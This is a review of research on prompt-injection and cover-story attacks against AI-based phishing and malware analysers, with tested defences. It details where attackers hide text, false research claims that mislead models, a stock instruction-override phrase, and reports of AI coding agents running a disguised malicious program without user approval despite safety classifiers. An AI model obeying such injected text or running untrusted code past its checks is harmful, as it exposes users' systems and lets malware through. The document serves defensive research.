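A page that looks like Microsoft's login form but has a random address shows two of the clearest signs of phishing. A training exercise would show both, since it has to imitate a real login page and can't use Microsoft's address. A cover story that presents the page as a training exercise therefore gives an innocent explanation for the evidence that should have exposed it. Choi and colleagues' cover story for Windows malware, which was about a security product, worked in much the same way.

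In one answer, GPT-5 accepted that a page was an academic experiment with dummy parts and was not meant to collect data. It treated the page's unrelated address as support for this. Koide and colleagues found that models tended to trust claims involving a university or an authorised security team, although anyone can type such a claim into a page.

The templates' links and scripts pointed to local dummy files, which may have made the stories easier to believe. GPT-5's stated reasons for its verdict included these "harmless local links/scripts." The page was a research mock-up, so the model's description was partly right. Some real phishing pages would contain stronger evidence against the story, such as a form that sends the password to an unrelated server.

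Koide and colleagues argue that their success rates are lower bounds, because models know these ten brands and their genuine addresses unusually well. That is a good reason to expect higher rates for obscure brands, but the dummy files could have inflated the measured rates. A revised version of the paper includes real phishing sites imitating 25 brands, among them DHL, Netflix and PayPal. These sites are a better test of whether the stories work without supporting dummy files, whereas the rates for the 2,000 pages are based only on the templates.

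### Faint text and better vision

Messages in parts of the page that the browser doesn't draw generally worked better than messages on the screen. With the simple prompt, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 13 of 250 cases (5.2 percent) when the message was in faint print at the top of the page, and in 784 of the other 1,750 cases (44.8 percent). Llama 4 failed on 98.6 percent of pages with a message in an HTML comment and on 63.2 percent of those with faint print.

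An analyser must read images well to recognise a copied logo or a login form drawn as a picture. This ability can also expose it to an attacker's instructions, written in text too small or pale for a person to notice. A filter that searches only the page's source will miss text inside an image.

Results from Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models, provide some evidence for this. Even with InjectDefuser, the researchers' defence, it failed on 18.4 percent of pages with faint print, but on only 0.4 percent of pages with text in images. Koide and colleagues suggest that Gemma couldn't read the visual text well enough to be misled by it. This explanation fits the images better than the faint print, which Gemma could read without vision because it was also in the page source as ordinary characters.

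A smaller experiment tested vision alone by giving the models only screenshots. The researchers took two tasks from the earlier phishing detectors PhishLLM, KnowPhish and PhishAgent. One was to decide whether a page asks for login details, and the other was to name the brand it represents. They built their own version of the second task because the details of the original systems weren't public. Each task used 40 pages with faint text.

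| Task | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the page ask for login details? | 8 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Which brand does it represent? | 5 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

GPT-5 had mostly resisted faint text when it judged whole pages, but here it was one of the easier models to mislead. The researchers attribute this to capable models paying closer attention to small details in the input, and so acting on subtle instructions that weaker models overlook. The evidence for this is thin. The test used only four different messages, and the difference between five errors and one on the brand task could easily be chance. Llama 4 also did worst on one task and tied for best on the other, so vision can't be the only factor.

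### When one wrong answer decides the verdict

Some detectors first name the brand a page appears to belong to, then compare that brand with the page's address. If a page looks like PayPal but isn't on PayPal's domain, the detector reports phishing. An attacker who changes the brand named in the first step can keep the detector from finding a mismatch in the second, even though it does the comparison correctly.

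*MemoPhishAgent* (2026) tests this on 500 web addresses collected from social media. Many phishing pages sit on legitimate hosting services, such as Google's site builder. The researchers edited screenshots of such pages to include a statement that the page was the hosting company's official website. A two-step detector that accepted the statement would find that the brand matched the domain and conclude that the page was safe.

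| System | Recall without the text | Recall with the text | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step detector | 80% | 52% | 83% | 50% |
| MemoPhishAgent | 90% | 88% | 96% | 86% |

MemoPhishAgent, the researchers' own system, uses several tools to examine a page's text, links and images, and stores its verdicts on similar pages. The researchers attribute its small loss of recall to this variety of evidence, since one altered screenshot affects only one tool. They did not also put the same statement in the page's source, which could have misled several tools at once, as in Santos-Grueiro's tests on compiled programs.

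The fall in accuracy is harder to explain. The researchers say they added the text to phishing pages, which should affect only the number of phishing pages missed. The two-step detector's recall fell by 28 points, which could have lowered its accuracy by at most 28 points even if all 500 pages had been phishing, but the reported fall in accuracy is 33 points. MemoPhishAgent lost ten points of accuracy and only two of recall. Unless the figures contain a mistake, both systems also made more errors on harmless pages during the attack. *MemoPhishAgent* calls its system robust, which is fair for the share of phishing it caught but overlooks a possible increase in false alarms.

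An attacker can openly claim that a page is official, because the claim deceives the visitor too. In March 2026, Unit 42 described a phishing site that imitated the betting company 1win and claimed in its visible footer to be the official site for India. Unit 42 thinks the attacker wanted AI search tools to recommend the site. The claim might also influence a phishing detector that relies on the page itself to identify which company it belongs to.

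### Text in the address and the meaning of success

Koide and colleagues also left the pages unchanged and put messages only in the address. They tested five short messages in four parts of the address for each of the ten brands, which made 200 cases.

| Prompt | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Detailed | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0% |

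With the simple prompt, the attacker succeeded at similar rates against GPT-5 and Llama 4, but the two models failed in different ways. All 40 successes against GPT-5 were refusals caused by a single message containing the familiar order to ignore previous instructions. GPT-5 refused every time that message appeared. Llama 4 rarely refused. Most of its failures came from a false claim about the page's purpose, which led it to call the page safe.

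If only a "not phishing" verdict counted as a successful attack, the success rate would fall from 20 percent to zero against GPT-5 but stay near 22 percent against Llama 4. Grok's 67 failures were mainly errors from a content filter that had flagged the same instruction as an attempt to get around its rules. If more than half were such errors, Grok gave a false clean verdict on fewer than 17 percent of the pages.

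The detailed prompt nearly eliminated the failures on both GPT-5 and Grok, even though the addresses still contained the order. The refusals and filter errors therefore didn't depend on the phrase alone. This improvement also shows that Grok's poor result with the detailed prompt on the 2,000 pages doesn't apply to every kind of attack.

*Clouding the Mirror* gives no such breakdown for the 2,000 pages, but the types of message allow a rough estimate for GPT-5. The estimate assumes that all the successful cover stories and changes of role produced a "not phishing" verdict, and that all the other successes were refusals or unreadable answers. With the simple prompt, 461 pages would have received a "not phishing" verdict, or 23 percent instead of 39.9 percent. The real number could be lower, because some changes of role also break the answer's format, or higher, because an odd request may also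 distract the model and cause it to misjudge the page.

The success rates for cover stories would probably change least. These messages don't ask the model to refuse or to answer in another format, so nearly all of their successes should be false clean verdicts, which count under either definition. Since cover stories were the most effective messages on GPT-5, a narrower definition would lower the average without removing the most serious problem.

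An operator could counter attacks that make the model refuse to answer or answer in the wrong format by treating every failure as phishing, but Koide and colleagues point out that this would also flag harmless pages whenever the model's service failed for an unrelated reason.

### What has turned up on real pages

To see whether phishers already used such messages, Koide and colleagues searched urlscan.io, a public service that records what web pages contain, for pages marked as malicious that contained typical injection phrases. They found no clear examples. This suggests that direct commands were rare on known phishing pages. But the search would miss a cover story worded like an ordinary notice, and a page that had evaded every detector wouldn't have been marked as malicious.

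Unit 42 did find a scam page that used many of the same hiding places. The page, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, advertised "military" sunglasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to get an AI advertisement reviewer to approve it. The author used invisible elements, text in the background colour, several languages and encoded messages that the page decoded only after it had loaded. Some of the attempts had numbered labels in the code.

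Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advertisement reviewer. Repeating the message may not have helped. Koide and colleagues tested only one message per page, but in Cloudflare's experiment with malicious scripts, a very large number of reassuring comments made most models more suspicious.

In a much larger search, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on about 11,700 pages. Roughly 70 percent were in parts of the page that browsers don't render. Most of the instructions had nothing to do with phishing. Website owners were often trying to stop AI systems from copying their content, to expose automated visitors or to promote themselves. The most common message was a request for random numbers.

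Khodayari and colleagues tried messages of this kind on 13 models, which complied in at most 8 percent of cases. In Koide and colleagues' test with the simple prompt, success rates were 40 to 85 percent. However, the two experiments measured different things. Khodayari and colleagues asked the models to summarise pages, and 99 percent of the messages they had collected were direct orders to drop the task. They searched for messages using a list of 3,963 known phrases, so they were unlikely to find cover stories, which worked best on GPT-5.

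Compliance also depended on the format of the page. The 8 percent was for smaller models reading plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its structure. Without the HTML, a model can't tell that a sentence came from a hidden element. But Koide and colleagues gave their models the full HTML, and Llama 4 still failed on nearly every page with a message in a comment. Including the HTML helps only if the model treats hidden text as suspicious.

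## Defences that have been tested

Operators can remove misleading text before the model reads it, check a suspicious item's claims against outside evidence, or tell the model to distrust the item's contents. They can also validate the model's answer and restrict what the model can do. Researchers have measured several of these defences, but nearly always against attack texts fixed in advance. Such tests tend to overestimate how well a defence works, because an attacker who knows how it works can rewrite the text to get around it.

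### Telling the model to distrust the item

Choi and colleagues tested a defensive prompt on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model their cover story had misled most often. They warned the model that an attacker controls a file's strings, section names and metadata, and told it to verify any claims a file contains about itself. They didn't mention cover stories, so the prompt wasn't tailored to their own attack. They then tested the model on the 35 altered Windows programs with and without the prompt, at the same time and using the same model version.

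| Verdict | Ordinary prompt | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 29 | 15 |
| Suspicious or unknown | 2 | 7 |
| Malicious | 4 | 13 |

The model labelled fourteen files benign only with the ordinary prompt and none benign only with the defensive prompt, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But even with the defensive prompt, the model labelled 43 percent of the malware benign. Because there were so few files, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 59 percent.

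The remaining errors may have occurred partly because the model had little to verify the claims with. The evidence builder didn't supply any confirmed facts about a file's origin, so Gemini could treat the story as doubtful and compare it with the program's functions, but couldn't establish who had made the program. A warning helped much less in Liu and colleagues' test on a small model, where a defensive instruction hardly reduced the effect of false criteria.

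Adding a paragraph to a prompt takes almost no effort, but it might lead the model to flag more benign software. Choi and colleagues couldn't measure this because they tested only malware. They also used the same cover story in both conditions and didn't try one written by an attacker who had seen the defensive prompt.

### Checking claims against outside evidence

A provenance check compares a claim about an item's origin with evidence such as a digital signature. A software company signs a program with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the holder of that key signed exactly this file. Choi and colleagues propose that the evidence builder check the signature and compare the name on its certificate with the file's claimed publisher. The builder could also compare the file's name, size and version format with those of the genuine product. The model would receive each claim labelled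 as verified, unverified or contradicted. For Linux programs, they suggest checking package and build records instead.

The researchers haven't tested any of this, but there is good reason to expect it to work against their own cover story. They made the malware pose as a real commercial security product, and the makers of such products normally sign them. An attacker who expected a signature check could disguise the malware as something people don't expect to be signed, such as a tool for an authorised penetration test. That cover story was less effective in the undefended test, but about half of the programs using it were still judged benign.

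Attackers sometimes steal signing keys, so a valid signature doesn't prove a program is safe. Many honest developers never sign their work, so an operator can't treat every unverified claim as a lie without raising many false alarms.

For web pages, the equivalent evidence is a list of each brand's real domains. InjectDefuser, the defence that Koide and colleagues present in *Clouding the Mirror*, can use such a list. Its software takes a likely brand name from the page's title and metadata, looks up the brand's domains and adds them to the prompt. The model can then compare them with the page's address instead of relying on what it learned in training.

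Koide and colleagues point out that keeping the list complete and current is expensive. Another weakness is that the attacker writes the title and metadata. A phishing page could show visitors a copied PayPal logo while naming a different company in its metadata, and the software would then look up the wrong domains. The researchers didn't test this.

### Cleaning up code before the model reads it

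CASHEWS, a tool that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built for npm packages, is ordinary software that shortens JavaScript before a model reads it. It first decodes scrambled code, repeating this if one layer hides another. Next it separates modules bundled into a single file and drops code that can't affect sensitive operations such as sending data or running commands. It also deletes comments and shortens long names and strings.

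Decoding a file can by itself change a model's verdict. DeepSeek V4 Flash first classified one package as probably a commercial library for Google Ads. After CASHEWS decoded the file, the model reported that a licence-checking function was sending system information and licence credentials to a fixed web address.

The main test used 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, 166 of them malicious. If a cleaned file was still too long, the scanner used only the three parts with the most sensitive operations. The table shows the results for a scanner that makes a single call to the model, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

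| Model | Missed, original files | Missed, cleaned | Missed, cleaned with fallback | False alarms, original | False alarms, cleaned with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 61 | 46 | 35 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58 | 44 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57 | 40 | 26 | 0 | 3 |

Much of the improvement probably came from reading files that the scanner had previously skipped. About 30 percent of the original files were too long for it, and the researchers counted every skipped file as a benign verdict.

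Cleaning took a median of 30 seconds per large file. The paper reports a net saving of 34.6 percent on these files because the model has fewer tokens to read. But reading files that the scanner used to skip adds cost, so with GPT-5.6 Luna the bill for all 512 files rose from $6.26 to $12.07.

On the full collection of 4,884 files, most of them much smaller, cleaning sometimes made detection worse. In a scanner that calls the model several times per file, GPT-5.6 Luna missed 9.5 percent of the malicious files before cleaning and 13.1 percent afterwards, even with the fallback. The researchers therefore recommend CASHEWS mainly for large files. They are all affiliated with Socket, which sells package scanning and supported the work, but they did report these worse results.

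Nobody has measured how well CASHEWS protects a model from text written to mislead it. Deleting comments would remove the passage about weapons at the top of the Hades files, but it might not have removed the similar passage in JFrog's sample, which Cohen says was not a comment. When CASHEWS abbreviates a string, it keeps the beginning and the end, and a short message would survive whole. In the paper's illustration, the first and last words of an instruction to the model survive.

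Noirot Ferrand and colleagues discuss attackers who know how CASHEWS works. Such an attacker might place malicious code where CASHEWS is likely to discard it, so the tool keeps the original code when its analysis looks unreliable. An attacker might also write a file that takes an extremely long time to process, so the researchers set limits on time and memory. If a file exceeds a limit, CASHEWS skips the step concerned and the file still goes to the model. They didn't run either attack, so how well these safeguards work is unknown.

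PyGuard, which detects malicious Python packages, also cuts files down to the relevant code (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Cutting the Gordian Knot*). A model extracts the code around sensitive operations and turns it into a sequence of simple actions, such as opening a connection and then redirecting a program's input to it. PyGuard compares this sequence with 304 patterns that the researchers derived partly from the mistakes of older tools. If the sequence matches a pattern that had occurred only in malicious code or only in harmless code, that match determines the verdict. Otherwise, the model decides after seeing similar examples.

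In a test on 4,757 packages, PyGuard missed 19 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2 harmless ones. The researchers also obfuscated 2,069 packages with a publicly available tool. Among these, PyGuard missed 10 malicious packages and wrongly flagged 25 of the 1,019 harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 without the patterns wrongly flagged 637. PyGuard therefore largely avoided the false alarms that obfuscation caused in Böke and Torka's experiment. It took an average of 34 seconds and cost about 2 cents per package.

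Guo and colleagues argue that extracting only the relevant code leaves less room for prompt injection, but they didn't test this. PyGuard extracts the code with a language model that has to read the whole file, so injected text could still make that model leave out the malicious part, and the later steps would never receive it. CASHEWS doesn't have this particular weakness because it selects code with a conventional program, which can't follow injected instructions.

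The researchers also argue that adding harmless actions wouldn't help an attacker, since PyGuard can recognise a malicious sequence even with other actions in between. That seems plausible for a simple disguise, but they obfuscated the packages with a general-purpose tool and didn't test an attacker who looks for code that fits a harmless pattern.

### Combining defences, and the false alarms

InjectDefuser combines the list of brand domains with a defensive prompt and a check on the model's output. The prompt encloses the page between markers that contain an unpredictable identifier, so an attacker can't easily forge the closing marker and make later text look like the operator's. It also gives the model the parts of the web address separately and tells it to ignore any instructions in the page. The output check requires the answer to have the expected fields and types, so it would catch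 a reply such as the bark GPT-5 gave when it answered as a police dog.

Koide and colleagues tested this combination on the 2,000 imitation login pages, on the pages with messages only in the address, and on 225 pages made by adding messages to 25 real phishing sites. They also ran it on 250 ordinary, little-visited websites to measure false alarms.

| Test of InjectDefuser | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
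|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 2,000 imitation pages | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Attack success, 225 altered real pages | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Attack success, 200 altered addresses | 0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, 250 harmless sites | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 25.2% |

On the imitation pages, every model did better with InjectDefuser than with either ordinary prompt, but the benefit varied widely. With the defence, GPT-5 failed on 5 of the 2,000 pages, while Llama 4 failed on well over half. Koide and colleagues conclude that the defence depends on the underlying model's ability to keep the operator's instructions apart from the page's text.

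GPT-5's near-perfect result also didn't carry over to real phishing pages, where it failed on 20 of 225. The researchers used fewer kinds of message there, but that probably doesn't explain the higher failure rate, because InjectDefuser had stopped nearly every message on the imitation pages. The combination also wasn't always the best option. On altered addresses, Grok 4 Fast failed in 8 percent of cases with InjectDefuser and 2 percent with the ordinary detailed prompt.

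These figures may overstate the protection against a new cover story. The defensive prompt warns against claims that a page is for research, education or a demonstration, and several of the cover stories in the test made those claims. Choi and colleagues avoided this overlap in their prompt for malware. Koide and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the defence against attackers who adapt to it. They also report results only for the three parts together, so an operator can't tell how much any one part would help on its own.

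Gemma 3 improved with InjectDefuser, but its false positive rate rose from 6.5 percent with the simple prompt to 25.2 percent. At least some of its apparent resistance to the attacks may therefore come from a greater tendency to label any page as phishing.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 web pages, 100 of which are phishing. At Gemma 3's rate, the analyser would raise about 25,200 false alarms, and at GPT-5's 1.2 percent, about 1,200. Even if both models caught every phishing page, about one in 253 of Gemma 3's alerts would be real, compared with one in 13 of GPT-5's. Gemma 3 would produce too many alerts to review by hand, and GPT-5's would still keep a small team busy.

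GPT-5's rate is based on only three errors among 250 sites, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 percent. The rate was 1.6 percent with the simple prompt, so there is no sign that InjectDefuser made GPT-5 more likely to flag harmless sites. InjectDefuser also adds little time or expense. It accounted for about 3 of the 15 seconds that GPT-5 took per site, and the extra prompt text would add roughly $72 per 100,000 pages.

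### When the analyser gives no verdict

An output check can detect a refusal or a garbled answer, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the item. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result, never as a pass, and sending the file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. The attacker then gains at most a delay. Cohen also recommends continuing to run detectors that don't use AI. In JFrog's sample, these could detect the unexpected installation script regardless of the model's output.

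Cohen drew these rules from a single file and didn't measure their effect. How practical they are depends on how many harmless items end up without a verdict, which can be a considerable number for large files. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues counted unread files as benign in their tests to reflect real deployments, where checking all such files by hand would be impractical at the scale of npm, so a company might be unable to follow Cohen's rule even if it knew about it.

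CASHEWS could make it much easier for a team to examine by hand the files a scanner leaves unread. In most of the configurations tested on the full collection of 4,884 files, the scanner left roughly 150 files unread, a little over 3 percent. With CASHEWS and its fallback, it left fewer than ten. Half of this collection was malicious, though, so the proportions on a real registry would differ.

An attacker who knew of the rule could try to overload the human reviewers by submitting thousands of files with refusal triggers. Sending the files to automated tools first would help, since those tools don't refuse.

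### Treating injected text as evidence

Cohen also suggests that an attempt to manipulate the analyser should count against a file. The manipulative text in Skynet and in the fake ESLint package helped security companies recognise both. When Choi and colleagues ran small pilot tests of their cover story, contradictory details also led the model to conclude that a file was posing as something else, and it recognised repeated legal text as padding. They suggest that defenders look for such signs and for text within a program that justifies its behaviour.

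Noirot Ferrand and colleagues argue against treating text that resembles a prompt as sufficient proof of malice, because in their threat model harmless packages may contain it too. A tool that tests chatbots for prompt injection has to include examples of it, as do the test files of a scanner that looks for it and the published data from many experiments on the subject. Software for AI agents often contains instructions to a model as part of its normal operation.

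The Java testing tool jqwik is a harder case. In May 2026, its maintainer was reported to have added an instruction for AI coding agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. A scanner would be right to warn about this text, because an agent that followed it could destroy a programmer's work. But labelling jqwik as ordinary malware would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the tool steals passwords or opens a back door.

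Nobody appears to have measured how many false alarms the rule would cause. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI systems on about one web page in 100,000, mostly unrelated to phishing, so a rule based on similar phrases would add roughly one false alarm to the 1,200 in the example above. False alarms would be much more common for a security company scanning its own test files, or for a registry that hosts many AI tools.

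The estimate applies only to recognisable instructions, and an attacker who knew of the rule could switch to a cover story worded like normal documentation. Harmless files can also contain instructions to a model, so it seems sensible to treat injected text as a reason to inspect a file more closely, and to require other evidence before calling it malware. Exempting anything in a folder named "tests" would be a mistake, because an attacker can choose the folder's name. An exemption for publishers whose identity the operator has verified would be harder to abuse.

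Deleting comments from a file before searching them protects the model but also discards a clue. An operator can keep both the protection and the clue by searching the original file first, then giving the model the cleaned version.

### Limits on what the analyser can do

An analyser that can run commands as well as read files may infect the computer it works on, in addition to giving a wrong answer. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed that responses from malicious web servers could hijack AI security agents, potentially giving an attacker access to the user's system. They tested the attack on CAI, an open framework, and described a defence with several layers.

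In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated a similar danger in widely used products. In their attack, known as Friendly Fire, they asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to security-test a copy of a real open-source library. They had added a malicious program to the copy, along with documentation that made running it look like a routine part of the review. Both agents ran the program without asking the user. According to The Hacker News (2026), these were stock installations with an autonomous mode switched on, in which the agent approves its own commands.

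The attackers in this test, unlike those in most of the tests above, had planned for the defences. In the autonomous modes, a classifier is supposed to stop dangerous commands or refer them to a person. Milanov and Khlaaf also expected Claude Code to inspect the program before running it, so they disguised it. They avoided explicit instructions because existing safeguards would probably have caught them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither model found the injection. A rule that looks for text addressed to the analyser would probably have missed it too.

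Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack on Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files weren't part of the genuine library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both models still ran the program. The researchers say they repeated the attack successfully "numerous times", but they give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack fails.

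The researchers advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to let an AI agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. They would also rule out agents whose output informs security-critical decisions. Read literally, this would exclude many agents that only read files and give verdicts. In its summary of the research, the AI Now Institute goes further and advises against using agentic AI in cyber defence at all. The experiment strongly supports keeping agents that read untrusted files away from unrestricted commands, but it gives much less support for abandoning analysers that can't run anything, because the researchers didn't test any.

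Milanov and Khlaaf don't think a sandbox or human approval would solve the problem. They cite two flaws disclosed in Claude Code's own sandbox in 2026, and research showing that people who approve many requests in a row stop checking them carefully. However, they didn't try to escape from a sandbox or test their attack on people. Malware analysts have long run dangerous programs on isolated machines that they can erase. This isolation can fail, but an attacker needs a second flaw to escape, and until they find one, a machine without passwords or access to the company's network gives them little to steal.

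Restrictions on commands have an advantage over a defensive prompt because they don't depend on the model's judgement. If an analyser has no tool for running programs, no text in a file can make it run one. However, this weakens the analysis, because some malware reveals its code only while running. A compromise is to have conventional software control what runs and for how long. CASHEWS already does this when it needs a file's own start-up code to unscramble the rest of the file. It runs only that code, in a sandbox, for at most five seconds.

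## Whether language-model analysers are more brittle than older detectors

Few defences for language-model analysers have been tested against attackers who adapt to them, so an operator might wonder whether a feature-based detector would be safer. That depends on which is more brittle, meaning easier to defeat by changing a malicious item while keeping it harmful.

Brittleness has several parts, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another. An attack may require a copy of the detector and weeks of work, or only a text editor. It may work on the first attempt or need a hundred attempts with feedback after each. A change that defeats one product may not affect another. A failure may slow the review or lead the detector to state confidently that the malware is safe. Some attempts also leave traces that help the defender.

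Language models may be less brittle than older detectors because they respond to what a text or program means, so new wording or an unfamiliar sample should affect them less than it affects a detector that counts words or matches bytes. But they may be more brittle in another way, because an attacker can include text that gives the model instructions, argues that the sample is harmless, or triggers a refusal, none of which works against a signature.

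### The same programs on Gemini and Windows Defender

The most direct comparison comes from Choi and colleagues, who also scanned their altered Windows programs with Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus software. Defender detected 39 of the 50 original programs, but missed 10 of those 39 (26 percent) after the researchers added the cover story. Adding the cover story changed 30 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35 malicious verdicts to benign (86 percent).

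Gemini was clearly more brittle than Defender here. But GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of the 35 programs benign, and the gap between none of 35 and 10 of 39 is too large to be explained by chance. The order changes again if a "suspicious" verdict counts as a failure, because Claude rated 15 of the 35 programs as less than malicious and GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 that way. The test recorded only whether Defender detected a file, so the comparison depends on what an operator does with files that a language model calls suspicious.

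Defender can't interpret the meaning of a cover story. Choi and colleagues think the added section, text and metadata disturbed the file properties that Defender's signatures and rules depend on. They don't report scanning copies padded with the same amount of meaningless data, which would have shown whether the content of the addition mattered. If Defender recognised some of the ten programs by a hash of the whole file, changing a single byte in each would have stopped it from recognising them.

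Defender detected none of the 40 Linux programs even before the change, so it looks robust on these files only because it had no detections to lose. With the cover story in place, even Gemini still called 22 of the 40 malicious.

The paper doesn't report how many Windows programs escaped both Gemini and Defender, which an operator using both would want to know. If the two failures were independent, multiplying the rates would give about 22 percent, but the paper's totals allow a wide range. At least 24 of the original 50 programs must have been caught by both, and anywhere from none to ten of the programs that both caught could then have escaped both.

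Evading one detector may not be independent of evading the other, and the correlation could be positive or negative. In a small program, the added material makes up a larger share of what the model reads and shifts the file's measured properties further, so small programs might evade both detectors. But the story about a security product best suits programs that record keystrokes and capture the screen. Defender may have several signatures for common malware of that type, in which case the files most likely to mislead Gemini would be the least likely to evade Defender.

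### How little it took to evade older detectors

Low-effort evasion is much older than language models. In 2005, researchers described the "Good Word" attack on spam filters that weigh the words in a message. The sender adds words that are common in ordinary mail until they outweigh the suspicious ones.

In *PhishSigma++*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 29,142 emails, half of them malicious. They padded the malicious emails with text from harmless ones until the added text made up four fifths of each message. SpamBayes, a word-based filter, caught more than 90 percent of the malicious emails before the padding and about 1 percent after it, judging by the published scores. A phishing classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model that labels text but doesn't take instructions, went from catching 94 percent to catching about 61 percent. The attack needed no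 knowledge of either detector and no feedback.

The researchers' own detector fell only from about 96 to 94 percent. It checks features that padding doesn't change, such as whether the sender's domain matches the brand named in the message and the address behind a link. Shang and colleagues also retrained it on padded emails, which they didn't do for SpamBayes or DistilBERT. Retraining can't fully explain the result, because another word-based system was also retrained and still lost more than 40 percent of its score. Nobody tested attacks on the checks themselves, such as registering a domain closer to the brand's name.

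Malware detectors had similar weaknesses. Choi and colleagues mention early attacks on neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, in which researchers calculated which byte changes would lower the score. Later attacks copied content from harmless programs into malware, guided only by the detector's output.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) reports that classifiers using EMBER, a standard set of measurements of Windows programs, perform well on ordinary files but are generally vulnerable to attack. Every malicious sample evaded one of these classifiers, which labels a program according to the programs most similar to it. The same type of classifier resisted 93.5 percent of the attacks when it used a different, hand-designed set of measurements. A long list of measurements gives the detector more information but also includes more fragile properties that an attacker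 can change.

### Misspelled emails and five classifiers

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, measured how far deliberate misspelling could lower the detection rate of five common types of trained classifier. They used 498 phishing emails and an attack called DeepWordBug, which adds, deletes, swaps or replaces up to 30 characters per email. It starts with the most influential words and checks the classifier's response as it goes.

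| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Average queries per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 88.0% | 3.0% | 76 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 83.5% | 65.7% | 137 |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 33.3% | 109 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 92.4% | 28.5% | 100 |
| Support vector machine | 84.3% | 2.2% | 71 |

All the emails were phishing, so accuracy here is the share that the classifier caught. Accuracy under attack varied greatly by type of classifier, and the one that was most accurate beforehand was not the most robust. The limits on the attacker mattered just as much. When a second attack could change only one character per word, and only a limited number of words, logistic regression still caught 80.9 percent of the emails and the neural network 86.8 percent, even though the attacker made about 1,400 queries per email. The published random forest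 results for this attack are identical to those for DeepWordBug, probably by mistake.

The 3 percent for logistic regression is not directly comparable with Hasan and colleagues' rewording test, in which GPT-4o still caught 96 percent of the reworded emails, because the two attackers had very different resources. Kulal and colleagues gave theirs full access to the classifier and dozens of queries for every email, while Hasan and colleagues allowed one rewording and no feedback. If each rewording independently had about a 4 percent chance of getting past GPT-4o, 76 rewordings would produce at least one success 96 percent of the time, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries rather than from language models being sturdier.

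Rewording makes an email more fluent, while DeepWordBug adds errors, such as a zero in place of the "o" in "account". A word-based classifier may not recognise the misspelled word, but a language model can probably still read it. The victim can too, and may become suspicious. Against logistic regression, DeepWordBug altered 30 percent of the words in emails that averaged only 31 words after cleaning. It altered the cleaned text, from which capitals and common words had been removed, so nobody checked whether a complete email would still have fooled anyone.

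A spelling corrector can repair much of this damage. Kulal and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on spell-corrected emails and attacked those classifiers as well. After correction, logistic regression correctly classified 406 of the 431 attacked emails that had fooled it. But the attacker chose the misspellings without accounting for the corrector. An attacker who knew about it could look for errors that it would miss or change into a different, harmless word.

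### Changes made for another detector

A classifier may cope better with changes that an attacker developed against a different classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) trained a logistic regression classifier and a DistilBERT classifier, then tested both on 275 emails from a collection that other researchers had published in 2023. Those researchers had altered the emails with four attack tools, some of which replace whole words while others change characters. Because they did this before the two classifiers existed, they couldn't have tailored the changes to either one.

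Logistic regression caught 87.1 percent of the 163 phishing emails in this collection and DistilBERT caught 90.8 percent, compared with nearly 99 percent for both on ordinary test emails. This drop is much smaller than in most of the direct attacks by Kulal and colleagues. Overall accuracy fell further, to about 64 percent for both classifiers, mainly because logistic regression wrongly flagged 78 of the 112 harmless emails and DistilBERT wrongly flagged 85.

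Ahmed and Pourmoafi attribute the fall to the alterations, but they compared the altered emails with emails from other sources, not with the unaltered originals. They also tested the classifiers on a third collection of 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails that had not been altered to evade detection. The classifiers caught 85.0 and 89.0 percent of these, slightly less than they caught of the altered emails. Much of the fall may therefore have come from the emails being unfamiliar, with little due to the altered words.

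### Unfamiliar samples

This would support the argument that feature-based detectors struggle with anything unlike their training data. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) reports a more extreme example. The first version of its text classifier caught 98.6 percent of phishing messages in the usual test but only 0.8 percent in a separate set of real phishing. After the developers redesigned the training data, for instance by limiting how much came from any one source, the classifier caught 87.3 percent of the separate set. The weakness therefore lay largely in the training data, which a defender can change.

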